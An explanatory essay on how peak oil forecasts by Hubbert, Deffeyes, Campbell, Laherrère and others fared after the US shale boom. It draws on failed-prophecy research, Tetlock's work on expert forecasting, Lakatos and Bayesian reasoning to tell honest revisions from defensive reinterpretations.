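# How peak oil believers reinterpreted their forecasts after the shale boom

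## What peak oil advocates predicted, and what shale did to the forecasts

Peak oil is the moment when the world's rate of oil production reaches its highest level. Between about 2000 and 2008, a loose movement of geologists, oil analysts, investors and environmental activists used the phrase more narrowly, to mean an imminent peak caused by limits on supply. These peak oil advocates argued that world output would stop growing within a few years and then fall, and that economies built on cheap oil would suffer badly. Their favourite evidence was the United States, where production had peaked in 1970, about when the geologist M. King Hubbert had predicted, and had mostly declined since.

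American oil production then began rising again as companies learned to extract oil from shale and similar rock, and by 2018 it exceeded its 1970 level. World production also reached new records. Whether a given forecast failed, and how badly, depends on which liquids the forecaster counted, what date they gave and what they thought would happen after the peak.

### What counts as oil

Figures for world oil production in the same year can differ by more than 10 million barrels a day (mb/d), depending on which liquids they count. The smaller figure is usually crude plus condensate (light liquids that come up with the crude at the well). The larger is all liquids, which adds natural gas liquids such as propane, biofuels, and refinery gains (products take up more room than the crude that went in). Fabius Maximus' *Lessons from the hysteria about peak oil (2005-2013)*, a blog post hostile to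 the movement, tabulates both from US government data. Crude plus condensate rose from 73.9 mb/d in 2005 to 77.8 in 2014, while all liquids grew about twice as much, from 85.1 to 93.2.

Both measures are legitimate. All liquids is the figure to compare with total demand. But the economist James Hamilton objected in a 2013 Econbrowser post, *The death of peak oil*, that natural gas liquids do not make gasoline and that biofuels take a good deal of energy to produce. Jean Laherrère, a leading advocate and retired geologist from the French company Total, favored counting all liquids. He wrote in *Forecasting production from discovery* that he, his colleague Colin Campbell and Hubbert had all been wrong to forecast crude alone when the world reports its demand in liquids.

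Oil can also be classified by how it sits in the ground. Conventional crude flows to ordinary wells, though definitions differ over deepwater, polar and heavy oil. Tight oil, often called shale oil, is oil in rock of very low permeability. Oil shale is different, a rock that yields oil only after heating. *Peaking Oil Production*, an essay by the energy analyst Robert Hirsch and colleagues published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in about 2005, described conventional oil as light, high-quality oil that flows easily and unconventional oil as heavy and often tarlike. Tight oil fits neither description, because it is light, good crude that does not flow easily. It counts as crude plus condensate, so a forecast on that measure covers it even if the forecaster didn't have it in mind.

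### Hubbert's curve

Hubbert (1956) presented *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* at an oil industry meeting in San Antonio while working for Shell. He started from two facts about any finite resource. Production must begin and end at zero, and the area under a graph of yearly production equals the total ever extracted, which oil analysts call ultimate recovery. That total and the production record so far limit how the rest of the curve can be drawn. Hubbert put ultimate recovery in the United States at 150 billion barrels, of which the country had already used a little more than 50 billion. With that total, the curve had to peak at about 1965. Adding another 50 billion barrels, the equivalent of eight more East Texas fields, moved the peak only to about 1970.

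He drew those lines by hand. Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, a severe critique by a geologist, notes that Hubbert formally adopted the logistic equation only in 1982. The logistic version is what most writers now mean by a Hubbert curve. If Q is the amount produced so far, U is ultimate recovery and k is the initial growth rate, then yearly production P is

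P = kQ(1 − Q/U)

Early on, Q is much smaller than U, so the bracket is close to 1 and output grows exponentially at rate k. As Q approaches U, the bracket and production both fall towards zero. P peaks at kU/4, when half the oil is gone (Q = U/2).

If ultimate recovery (U) is 2,000 billion barrels and the growth rate (k) is 0.05, or 5 percent a year, production peaks at 0.05 × 2,000 / 4 = 25 billion barrels a year, about 68 mb/d, when the world has used 1,000 billion barrels. If the world reaches that point and ultimate recovery then proves to be 3,000 billion, the halfway mark moves to 1,500 billion. On a logistic curve, the time left before the peak is (1/k) × ln((U − Q)/Q), where Q is the amount used so far. Here that is 20 × ln 2, or about 14 years.

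Increasing U by half therefore delays the peak by 14 years. With k unchanged, the larger curve also implies that output should already be 33 billion barrels a year. Starting from 25 billion instead requires lowering k to 0.0375, which lengthens the delay to about 18 years and puts the peak near 77 mb/d. Advocates found this arithmetic reassuring because even a large error in U would postpone the peak by less than a generation, but a delay of that length would still make a forecast of a particular year wrong.

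The equation has no term for price or technology. They can affect the forecast only by changing U or k. Hubbert stated that his reserves were those "producible by methods now in use". He expected better recovery techniques to slow the decline after the peak without delaying the peak much. He also wrote that production passes through "one or several maxima", and gave Illinois as an example. Output there rose after 1905, sank for decades, then climbed to a much higher peak in 1940 once explorers had the seismograph.

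Deming thinks the Illinois case refutes the method, since a method that allows any number of peaks cannot predict one. That seems too strong, because a single curve can forecast tolerably well until someone opens up a new kind of rock. But the production record doesn't show when that will happen.

Even before shale, Hubbert's forecast was less accurate than his reputation suggested. He correctly predicted when American oil production would peak, but badly underestimated how much oil would be produced. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking* that the 1970 peak was nearly 20 percent higher than Hubbert had forecast, and that by 2000 American output was 2.3 times what his curve predicted.

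### The dated predictions

Hubbert's 1956 paper assumed ultimate recovery of 1,250 billion barrels of crude and put the world peak at about 2000. Hubbert (1973), in *Survey of World Energy Resources*, gave the same date. He later raised ultimate recovery to 2,000 billion barrels but moved the peak earlier, to about 1995, at 40 billion barrels a year, according to *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy*. The peak could come earlier despite the larger total because a higher maximum production rate uses up the oil faster. He had warned in 1956 that the date depended on the maximum rate he assumed.

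Campbell and Laherrère, who had each spent about forty years in the oil business, launched the modern peak oil movement with a forecast in Scientific American in March 1998. They estimated that the world had used some 800 billion barrels of conventional oil and had about 1,000 billion left, and predicted that production would begin to decline before 2010. The Christian Science Monitor's *World's Oil May Soon Run Low* reported at the time that scientists at the US Geological Survey expected a peak in 2005 and a scientist at the University of Colorado expected one in 2020, while detractors put it 50 to 100 years away. Laherrère later modelled all liquids and, assuming ultimate recovery of 3 trillion barrels, got a peak of 90 million barrels a day around 2010, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Debate over peak-oil issue boiling over, with major implications for industry, society* reported. Production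 of all liquids averaged 90.5 million barrels a day in 2012 and kept rising.

Kenneth Deffeyes, a retired Princeton geologist who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, made the most exact predictions. In 2003 he was "99 per cent confident" that the peak would come in 2004, according to *False Summit* (Monbiot, 2012), a column in which the environmental writer George Monbiot listed the movement's failed predictions, including his own. In January 2004 Deffeyes chose Thanksgiving Day, 24 November 2005. In *Join us as we watch the crisis unfolding* (Deffeyes, 2006), he corrected the date to 16 December 2005 and wrote, "My career as a prophet is over. I'm now an historian." His evidence was that production had risen only 0.8 percent in 2005 despite high prices, and that he saw nothing coming that was large enough to reverse the decline.

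According to Monbiot, the Texas oil investor T. Boone Pickens said in August 2004 that the world would never again pump more than 82 million barrels a day. By May 2005 he had raised the limit, saying, "I don't believe you can get it any more than 84 million barrels." The world was already producing 85.2 million barrels a day that month, by the US government's count of all liquids.

In a 2005 book, the investment banker Matthew Simmons argued that Saudi Arabia, then producing about 9 mb/d, could not materially raise its output. His forecast is harder to judge because it was about how much the country could produce, which output figures alone cannot settle. Monbiot reported in 2012 that the Saudis were producing 10 mb/d with another 1.5 mb/d in reserve. In 2025 they averaged only 9.6 mb/d, but Saudi Arabia has held back production by agreement with other exporters, so the lower figure does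 not show that it was unable to produce more.

Hirsch and his colleagues collected a dozen projections of when oil production would peak. The earliest, from an Iranian oil executive, was 2006–2007. The consultancy CERA expected the peak "after 2020" and Shell "2025 or later", while the energy economist Michael Lynch saw no peak.

For several years the pessimists seemed to be right. Total liquids production was mostly flat or falling from 2005 to 2009 while prices soared, and Pickens's forecast of $3 gasoline came true within about a year. His best-known opponent, Daniel Yergin of CERA, had written in 2005 that world capacity could reach 101 mb/d by 2010. Production at the end of 2012 was 89.3 mb/d. In 2013 Hamilton compared the two men's forecasts and thought Pickens had come closer to the truth, which was a fair judgement on the evidence then available.

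### Three claims in one

Advocates often presented as a single thesis what were really three claims, and the evidence for them is of very different quality.

One claim is that oil production will peak. Hardly anyone denies this, because the stock of oil is finite, but the peak need not be caused by scarcity. Deming cites Peter McCabe's work on Pennsylvania anthracite, where production followed a nearly perfect Hubbert curve because customers stopped wanting the coal, and plenty of it is still in the ground.

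The claim that the peak is near is much riskier, because it depends on an estimate of ultimate recovery, a decision about which liquids to count, and an assumption about what drillers will be able to do twenty years from now.

The claim that the peak will bring collapse requires the further assumption that neither substitutes nor thrift can fill the gap quickly enough. Hubbert made no such claim in his 1956 paper, though he was gloomier elsewhere. He wrote that a peak did not mean the United States would soon be destitute of liquid fuel, since other fossil fuels could supply it, and he devoted the rest of the paper to the promise of nuclear power. Campbell and Laherrère thought the transition need not be traumatic if governments prepared, although Campbell also told The Christian Science Monitor that the next century would be "a turning point for humanity". According to a Caltech notice for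 a lecture by Deffeyes, it might be too late for a soft landing, and in 2006 Deffeyes wrote that by 2025 "we're going to be back in the Stone Age". The geologist L. F. Ivanhoe spoke of "the inevitable doomsday". Richard Duncan, an electrical engineer, expected people to return to living as hunter-gatherers and named his theory after the Olduvai Gorge.

Because the first claim was certain, running the claims together made the others seem more certain too. In their essay, Hirsch and his colleagues conceded that forecasters had been announcing an imminent peak for more than a century and had always been wrong. They replied that oil production will peak someday, just as the wolf does eventually come in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. That is true, but it doesn't help predict when. They also had evidence, chiefly that companies were finding less oil each year than the world consumed, and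 they allowed that the peak might be more than a decade away. They argued for acting early because preparing too soon would waste some money, whereas preparing too late would bring severe hardship, since the change would be "abrupt and discontinuous". That argument can hold even if the predicted date is wrong, but it still depends on the harm being as bad as they described.

### How shale reversed the American decline

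Tight rock holds oil in pores so small and poorly connected that very little of it reaches an ordinary vertical well. Companies therefore drill down to the oil-bearing layer, turn the drill sideways, and follow the layer for a mile or more, so that the well touches far more of the rock. Crews then use hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, pumping in water, sand and chemicals at a pressure high enough to crack the rock. When the pressure comes off, the sand stays behind and props the cracks open, and oil seeps along them to the well. Output from each well drops steeply after the start, so companies have to keep drilling new ones.

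Both techniques were already known. Hirsch and his colleagues had listed economic horizontal drilling among the advances of the 1980s and 1990s, but American output had kept falling despite those advances. They inferred that higher prices and better technology would do little for the world's conventional oil either. That was reasonable given the data up to 2005, but they missed the effect of refining the two techniques together, in rock that few had thought worth drilling, at prices high enough to pay for the experiment. The results showed early in North Dakota, where production rose from 100,000 barrels a day in 2005 to 550,000 in January 2012, by Monbiot's figures.

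According to Deming, annual US oil production fell for 38 years to a low of 1.8 billion barrels in 2008, about 5 mb/d. In 2018 it reached 4.0 billion barrels, or 11 mb/d, and passed the 1970 record of 3.5 billion. By the end of 2021 the United States had produced a total of 239 billion barrels, more than the 200 billion Hubbert had used as his high estimate of all the oil the country would ever produce.

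US production has continued to rise since. *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, puts the 2025 average at 13.6 mb/d, up from 13.2 in 2024. Both were records for any country. These figures cover crude plus condensate and exclude natural gas liquids and biofuels. Nearly half of the 2025 total, 6.6 mb/d, came from the Permian Basin, which Texas shares with New Mexico. That is almost twice what all of Texas produced at its 1970 peak. In 2013, with the boom well under way, Hamilton wrote that he had heard nobody suggest Texas would ever get close to that peak again.

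Weekly US oil output went above 14 mb/d in the autumn of 2026. *The U.S. Set A New Record For Daily Oil Production* (2026), from the Belarusian news site Charter'97, reported EIA figures of 14.003 mb/d for the week ending 30 October and 14.032 mb/d for the week ending 13 November. The EIA often revises these preliminary weekly estimates, but the four-week average was also above 14 mb/d.

### The official forecast missed it too

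Professional forecasters also failed to foresee the boom in American oil. EIA's *Energy Trends to 2030*, the overview of the agency's 2008 outlook, shows US crude production rising from 5.1 mb/d in 2006 to a peak of 6.3 in 2018, then falling to 5.6 by 2030. The growth was to come from deep water in the Gulf of Mexico and from enhanced recovery, which means injecting gas or other fluids to push more oil out of old fields. The overview does not list tight oil as a source of growth. Actual production in 2018 was about 11 mb/d, roughly three-quarters more than the forecast.

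EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) acknowledges that tight oil production grew more than any of the agency's models had assumed. Even high-supply projections, which assume more oil in the ground and faster technical progress than the central forecast, underestimated how quickly production would grow.

Other forecasters also failed to foresee shale, so forecasts of total world production better show how the peak oil advocates differed from them. The International Energy Agency, which advises the governments of oil-importing countries, projected in 2008 that the world would produce 96 million barrels of liquids a day in 2015. Fabius Maximus compares this with an actual figure of 97.9 million for the third quarter of 2015, and admits that luck played a part, because the agency had not foreseen the 2008–09 recession. The EIA's 2008 outlook was wrong about the United States,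 but it also projected more oil from Brazil, Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and the Canadian oil sands, with OPEC exporters raising output to hold their market share. Two years earlier, Deffeyes had looked for a source big enough to matter, found none, and concluded that there would be none.

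## How to tell an honest revision from a defence of the belief

In 2006, a few months after Deffeyes's date for the peak had passed, Vaclav Smil wrote that the obsession with an imminent peak had "all the marks of a catastrophist apocalyptic cult". He repeated the charge in IEEE Spectrum in 2020, adding that the world had extracted nearly 14 percent more crude in 2018 than in 2005. Smil also made his own forecast in 2006, which has been right so far, that conventional oil would become relatively less important but very large volumes of oil would stay on the market through the first half of the century.

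His choice of word is understandable, but he made it before the shale boom, so it can't describe how advocates responded to the boom, and people in a cultish movement may still be right about oil. It would be more useful to test whether a forecaster who changes a forecast has learned something or is protecting a belief. Research on failed prophecies is the obvious place to start, although its most famous study is a poor one.

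### The flood of December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. The group repeatedly waited for saucers at the appointed times, but none came. Early on the 21st Martin wrote down a new message saying that humanity had been spared because her group had spread so much light. The believers, who had been turning most reporters away, then began to seek them out.

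*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) concluded that people who have invested heavily in a belief, and have fellow believers around them, may hold it more firmly after events contradict it and start seeking converts. Each convert makes the belief look more plausible, which eases the discomfort of the contradiction. Festinger called this discomfort cognitive dissonance.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, disputes nearly all of this using Festinger's newly unsealed papers. The argument depends on recruiting having risen after the prophecy failed, but Kelly shows that there was already plenty of it before. Martin had tried so hard to win over local high school students that parents complained and she got into trouble with the police. Her follower Charles Laughead had written to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, apparently none of them printed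 his letter, but Kelly found it in a UFO magazine from September 1954.

The researchers also helped to produce the response they reported. Martin's followers revered Riecken, one of the researchers, as "Brother Henry". On the night itself he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. She wrote the message about the reprieve only after he came back and declared that his doubts had gone. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the membership.

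Kelly's case is weaker on what happened afterwards. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead wondered whether their spirits had been lifted instead. Kelly counts this as abandoning the prophecy, but it looks at least as much like rewriting it. His stronger evidence is that the 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings never defend the flood prediction or the reprieve. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened. Kelly answers that only belief in the particular prophecy counts. Gulyas is judging the wider belief and Kelly the single prophecy. The same confusion is possible with oil, because an advocate can drop a date and keep every opinion that led to it.

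The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on Martin's group. Briefly's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* reports that the theory's defenders point to thousands of later experiments. They also say that Festinger's team set five conditions for belief to intensify and never expected it to happen every time. But the team's 1956 book is bad evidence that failed forecasters typically become more committed to their beliefs.

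### How groups explain a missed date

Later scholars mostly failed to find the burst of recruiting, and became more interested in how groups explained failed prophecies. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, uses a list of such explanations from the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt. A group may admit that it got the date wrong and set a new or vaguer one. It may blame some force, inside or outside the group, for interfering with the timetable. Or it may deny the failure and hold that the prophecy came true, at least in part.

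Melton thinks believers usually end up denying the failure by deciding that the event happened invisibly. Meanwhile, they repair the group by praying, singing and visiting one another. His best example is the Millerites, an American movement that expected Christ's return in 1843 and then in 1844. William Miller wrote, "I confess my error and acknowledge my disappointment," but few of his followers did the same. Some set new dates, and fewer people accepted each one. Hiram Edson's explanation lasted longer. He said that on 22 October 1844 Christ had entered the inner room of the heavenly sanctuary, rather than leaving the sanctuary for earth as the Millerites had expected. His explanation kept the date and made the claim impossible to check, and those who accepted it became the Seventh-day Adventists.

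Melton retells a 1962 case in which about 135 Pentecostals spent 42 days in fallout shelters waiting for a nuclear war. When they came out, they reread their prophecies and found that none had predicted an imminent attack. They decided that God had been testing them and using them to warn a sleeping world. Something similar happened in the comments under Fabius Maximus' post about peak oil. One reader recalled that The Oil Drum, a leading peak oil website, had expected the peak to bring cheap oil. Fabius Maximus, who had followed the site closely, remembered nothing like that.

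In a 1999 review of the research, the sociologist Lorne Dawson sorted the explanations groups give for failed prophecies into four kinds: that the event was spiritual, that it was a test of faith, that somebody misread the signs, or that somebody else was to blame. He found the results mixed but thought many groups survive, for reasons "much more complicated" than Festinger's (quoted in Aphelis' *If six o’clock rolls around and there are no major earthquakes*).

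Optimism about whether groups survive failed predictions may come from studying the ones that did. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that groups which collapse leave little for scholars to study, and that even in the published cases the most common outcome is that the group ends. The same bias could affect any account of peak oil, because advocates who kept publishing are easy to find and quote, while those who lost interest left few documents saying so.

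### What experts say when they are wrong

Respectable professionals make many of the same excuses. In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from people who analysed politics and economics for a living. Collins describes the method in *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book of that name. For each question, an expert rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. The three outcomes might be, for example, that a government would lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it.

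The project ran for almost twenty years and collected about 28,000 predictions. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* quotes the phrase that the average expert did about as well as a chimpanzee throwing darts. One group of experts did no better than chance, and worse than chance on long-range forecasts, while another beat chance by a modest margin. CXO Advisory describes the best forecasters as eclectic thinkers who tolerated counterarguments and hedged their predictions. The worst tended to explain everything by one big idea.

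Tetlock also checked whether experts whose forecasts had failed changed their minds as much as they should have. Often they did not, and he listed seven defences that they used. Applied to oil, they would run roughly as follows:

- The conditions for the forecast never held. It assumed cheap oil, and oil became expensive.
- An outside shock intervened, such as a recession or a flood of easy credit for drillers.
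- It nearly happened. Without one lucky shale field, output would have fallen.
- The forecast was right but early.
- It was the right mistake to make, because ignoring the danger would have been worse.
- Unlikely things sometimes happen, and this was one of them.
- The subject is too unpredictable for anyone to judge a forecast by its result.

A commenter on Fabius Maximus' post gave a pure example of "right but early", writing that the predictions he mocked "will ultimately come true".

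Any of these defences can be true. The 2008–09 recession, for example, was an outside shock. It also matters when a forecaster offers the defence. Hirsch and his colleagues said that preparing too early would cost less than preparing too late, and they said it before anyone knew the result, so they were giving a reason to act rather than an excuse. Experts whose forecasts come true seldom say they were nearly wrong, so it ought to raise suspicion that people use these defences only when their forecasts fail.

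A changed forecast is by itself very weak support for Smil's charge, because good forecasters also change their minds. In a master class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock listed active open-mindedness and finely graded probabilities among the things that improved forecasting. Principus (2022), a set of notes on Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner, includes a question that scientists must be able to answer: "What would convince me I am wrong?" An advocate who never moved a date would be more like a cultist, and a worse forecaster, than one who did.

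### Revisions that stick their necks out

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists routinely hold on to refuted theories and are often right to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he held that a research programme has a hard core of claims that its members won't give up, surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions they can change. Scientists can predict little from the core alone. For example, an astronomer can't use Newton's laws to predict tonight's sky without adding the masses and positions of the planets. When a prediction fails, something in the core or the belt must be false, but scientists can't identify which part by logic alone, so they keep the core and adjust the belt.

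The core of peak oil was the claim that a harmful peak was near, and the protective belt consisted of the assumptions that advocates used to predict when the peak would come.

Lakatos called a programme progressive if each new version predicts something that its predecessor and its rivals did not, and if some of those predictions come true. A programme is degenerating if its supporters only explain its failures after the event. An encyclopedia entry, *Lakatos, Imre (1922–1974)*, gives an example of each. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Newtonians proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Astronomers could look for that planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. The naturalist Philip Gosse believed that God had made the world in 4004 BC, but some fossils seemed much older. He proposed that God had created the fossils along with everything else, so no fossil could count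 against his belief.

Good science can look degenerate for a long time. Mercury's orbit didn't match the predictions of Newton's theory, and no unknown planet explained the difference. Astronomers still kept the theory for decades, until Einstein offered a better one, and Lakatos thought they were right. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearer stars should shift slightly as the earth moves, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, almost three centuries later. Lakatos's test therefore sets no deadline, and a stubborn believer can always say that the theory will recover. The test works better on a series of revisions than on one. Lakatos complained that Marxism's defenders had explained every failure, from rising wages to the Soviet quarrel with China, but had never predicted a surprising fact.

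### How far a belief should fall

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much a surprise ought to cost. Suppose that in 2008 an advocate is 70 percent sure that world oil production is about to peak for geological reasons. She thinks that American output has a 0.1 chance of doubling if she is right, and a 0.4 chance if she is wrong. (All these numbers are invented.) Then it doubles. Beforehand, the probabilities of the two routes to that result were

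imminent peak and a doubling: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

no imminent peak and a doubling: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

Her belief should therefore fall to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.12), or about 37 percent.

She might dispute the 0.1. The United States produced only about 5 of the world's 74 mb/d of crude plus condensate in 2008, so a doubling there need not prevent a world peak. If she raises the figure to 0.3, her belief falls only to 64 percent. That reply is fair if she had always thought America a poor guide to the world, but not if she had used the American decline as her favourite evidence. On the original numbers, a failure to double would have raised her belief to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.18), or 78 percent, so the doubling has to lower it.

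Now suppose she says, after the boom, that she meant a peak in conventional crude, which shale doesn't affect. On that reading, the probability of a doubling was 0.4 whether she was right or wrong, so the calculation becomes 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.12), which is 70 percent again. The boom no longer counts against her forecast, but it doesn't support it either, because her rivals gave it the same probability.

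The mistake is in starting the restated belief at 70 percent. Suppose that in 2008 she had really divided her 70 percent between a broad version, which made a boom very unlikely, and a narrow one, which allowed it:

| Belief | Before the boom | Chance of a doubling | After the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent peak in all oil | 60% | 0.05 | 16% |
| Imminent peak in conventional crude only | 10% | 0.4 | 21% |
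| No imminent peak | 30% | 0.4 | 63% |

Under the two versions together, a doubling still has a probability of 0.1, and their combined probability still ends at 37 percent. She is right to move from the broad version to the narrow one, which is now the likelier of the two. But the odds of the narrow version against no imminent peak are still 1 to 3. She can't assign it the old 70 percent unless she was already that sure of it in 2008, so what she wrote down at the time matters.

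### Four questions for a revised forecast

1. *Did the forecaster announce the change?* Miller did. So did Laherrère when he gave up forecasting crude alone. A forecaster who says instead that critics misread the original is keeping the old confidence for a new claim, and the only way to check is to go back to the original. Announcing a change is cheap, though, so a yes here is only mildly reassuring.

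2. *Does the new version risk a new prediction?* It should name a quantity and a date, and expect something that rivals think unlikely. Simply moving the date does pass this test, which is to its credit, but each missed date should lower confidence in the next. "Oil will peak eventually" does not pass, because nearly everyone agrees with it.

3. *Does it still support the old practical conclusion?* The chance of disaster is the chance of the peak multiplied by the chance that the peak brings disaster. If a peak in all oil has a 50 percent chance of wrecking the economy, then 70 percent confidence in that peak makes disaster 35 percent likely. If a peak in conventional crude has only a 5 percent chance of doing so, because other oil fills the gap, the same 70 percent confidence gives 3.5 percent. An advocate may defend the narrow peak quite correctly and still have lost the reason for stockpiling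 food.

4. *Would the opposite evidence have moved it the other way?* If high prices show that oil is running short, then low prices ought to suggest that it isn't. A forecaster who reads both as signs of shortage needs an account, preferably written beforehand, of which prices would show that there was plenty.

The question about risk matters most for people who want others to keep acting on their forecast. Someone who gives up the belief altogether doesn't need to make a new prediction.

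## Narrowing the forecast to conventional crude

As world output climbed, many advocates replied that the peak had come on time, but only in conventional crude. Richard Heinberg of the Post Carbon Institute, one of the movement's most widely read authors, made this argument in Resilience's *After the Peak* (2015). He wrote that Campbell had forecast a peak in conventional oil before 2010, and that its production had started drifting lower in 2005, "slightly ahead of forecast". He attributed the growth in total output to tar sands, tight oil and biofuels, which high prices had made worth producing.

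Not every forecaster can claim to have meant only conventional crude. Pickens's limits of 82 and 84 million barrels per day were far above world crude output at the time, so he must have meant all liquids. Campbell and Laherrère, though, may have meant conventional crude from the start.

### The wording in 1998

Campbell and Laherrère's Scientific American article *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998, reprinted by Resilience) loosely describes conventional oil as "readily accessible crude oil". After estimating how much of it remained, they wrote, "we conclude that the decline will begin before 2010." Later in the article, they again specified conventional oil and predicted that it would peak in the first decade of the 21st century, barring a global recession. Heinberg was right about the main forecast.

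Other passages make a broader forecast. The caption of a chart showing conventional and unconventional oil together says "a more permanent decline is less than 10 years away". Editors often write captions, but the main text is similarly imprecise. It says high prices might curb demand and hold production flat for perhaps ten years. By about 2010, however, many Middle Eastern countries would have used half their oil, and "World production will then have to fall."

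The distinction between conventional and unconventional oil hardly mattered in the late 1990s. In their conference paper *The End of Cheap Oil*, Zagar and Campbell put conventional oil at about 95 percent of all the oil ever produced and 90 percent of output at the time. If nine-tenths of the supply starts to fall, the total will fall too unless the other tenth grows very fast.

Campbell and Laherrère considered that possibility. They knew of 1.2 trillion barrels of heavy oil in Venezuela's Orinoco belt and more than 300 billion in the tar sands and shales (apparently oil shale, the kind that needs heating) of Canada and the former Soviet Union. But they doubted that the industry could find the time and money to develop them quickly enough. They expected unconventional sources to yield 700 billion barrels over the next 60 years, which they called a skeptical estimate. That averages 32 mb/d,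 about half of world production at the time. By their own estimate, then, there would eventually be plenty of substitutes, and their warning depended on a long delay before those substitutes arrived.

Campbell's definition of conventional oil varied. In *Depletion patterns show change due for production of conventional oil*, published in Oil & Gas Journal months before the 1998 Scientific American article, he classed polar oil and oil from enhanced recovery as "nonconventional." In the Scientific American article, he and Laherrère described deep water and the polar regions as places where explorers might still find conventional oil, though they thought little of the prospects. His later depletion tables used a narrower category, "regular conventional" oil, which excluded deepwater and polar oil, heavy oil, and the liquids from gas plants. Because deepwater output has been growing, a category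 without it will tend to peak earlier and fall faster.

### The subtraction

James Hamilton worked through the arithmetic in a second 2013 post, Econbrowser's *The peak in world oil production is yet to come*. World output of all liquids grew by 4.8 mb/d between 2005 and 2012, and most of the growth disappears in stages:

| What the total includes | Change, 2005–2012 (mb/d) |
|---|---|
| All liquids | +4.8 |
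| Crude plus condensate | +2.0 |
| The same, without US tight oil | about 0 |
| The same, without growth in Canadian oil sands either | about −0.8 |

The last two rows slightly overstate the loss because they subtract all 2.0 mb/d of US tight oil production in 2012, even though the United States already produced a little tight oil in 2005. Hamilton is still right that without tight oil and oil sands, the world would have produced less crude in 2012 than in 2005. But production of the remaining crude was nearly flat, falling only about 1 percent.

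Excluding natural gas liquids makes sense for anyone worried about gasoline supplies, but excluding tight oil is harder to justify because refineries make gasoline from it. Leaving out tight oil is useful for the geological question of how the world's older kinds of oilfield are doing, but it doesn't show whether drivers will run short of fuel.

Subtracting whatever grew can also mislead, because almost any industry looks stagnant without its fastest-growing products. Hamilton got much the same result by leaving out the United States and Canada, because declines in the North Sea, Mexico and Iran more than cancelled gains in Iraq, Russia and Angola. There is no geological basis for excluding just those two countries. Conventional crude is a more defensible category, since it depends on how easily oil flows through the rock and advocates were using it before the boom.

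### A peak with several dates

The strongest support for a conventional peak came from outside the peak oil movement, in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) November 2010 outlook. In its main scenario, crude output "never regains" its 2006 peak of 70 million barrels per day (mb/d), as Resilience's *IEA World Energy Outlook 2010 Now Out; a Preliminary Look* reported. Total production still rose to 96 mb/d by 2035 because of natural gas liquids and unconventional oil. The Christian Science Monitor's *International Energy Agency says 'peak oil' has hit. Crisis averted?* covered both the crude peak and the growth in total production.

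Advocates were delighted and somewhat indignant. Resilience's *The IEA's new peak* complained that the agency had gone from denying a conventional peak "in our lifetime" to announcing that it had happened four years earlier. But the IEA had already accepted a version of the narrow forecast in 1998, the year of the Scientific American article. According to S&P Global, the agency's outlook that year projected a conventional peak well before 2020. The agency expected unconventional oil to make up the difference, though it could not yet identify where much of that oil would come from.

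The date given for the conventional peak has since changed. In *Peak crude oil did not happen in 2018*, Alice Friedemann, an advocate who writes the blog Energy Skeptic, cites the IEA's 2018 outlook for a peak of 69.5 mb/d in 2008. Energy Bulletin's *Decline in world conventional oil output and peak oil* (2022) did a subtraction like Hamilton's with newer data and found the peak in July 2016. Laherrère had forecast in April 2015 that conventional oil would peak between 2015 and 2018, according to *Regional Oil Extraction and Consumption* (2016), a modelling paper. Two months before that forecast, Heinberg wrote that conventional oil had peaked ten years earlier.

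| Estimate | Peak in conventional crude | Level (mb/d) |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2010 | 2006 | 70 |
| IEA, 2018, as Energy Skeptic cites it | 2008 | 69.5 |
| Laherrère's forecast of April 2015 | 2015–2018 | about 73 |
| Energy Bulletin, 2022 | July 2016 | 74.2 |

Estimates of the peak year differ partly because the curve is so flat. The two IEA peaks differ by less than 1 percent, and a small correction to one large producer's past output could move the peak from 2006 to 2008. Definitions affect the level of the peak more than its date. Energy Bulletin subtracted only US tight oil and Canadian oil sands from crude plus condensate, and left in Venezuela's unconventional oil because good figures were hard to find.

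Estimates of how much conventional oil exists have also grown. Dividing the logistic formula for yearly production, P, by the amount produced so far, Q, gives P/Q = k(1 − Q/U), where U is ultimate recovery. Plotted against Q, this is a straight line that reaches zero when Q equals U. Analysts fit a line to past production and extend it to estimate U, but if output then exceeds what the line implies, the next fit gives a larger U. D. Coyne, commenting under Peak Oil Barrel's *OPEC Update, July 2022* (2022), noted that Campbell and Laherrère's 1998 total for conventional oil was 1,800 billion barrels, whereas this method now gives 2,500 billion. That moves the halfway point from 900 to 1,250 billion barrels. The world had used about 800 billion by the end of 1997, so at 25 to 27 billion a year it would have reached the new halfway point in about 2015. This is close to the 2016 peak, but the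 agreement is less impressive than it looks because the larger total comes from data that include the years after 1998.

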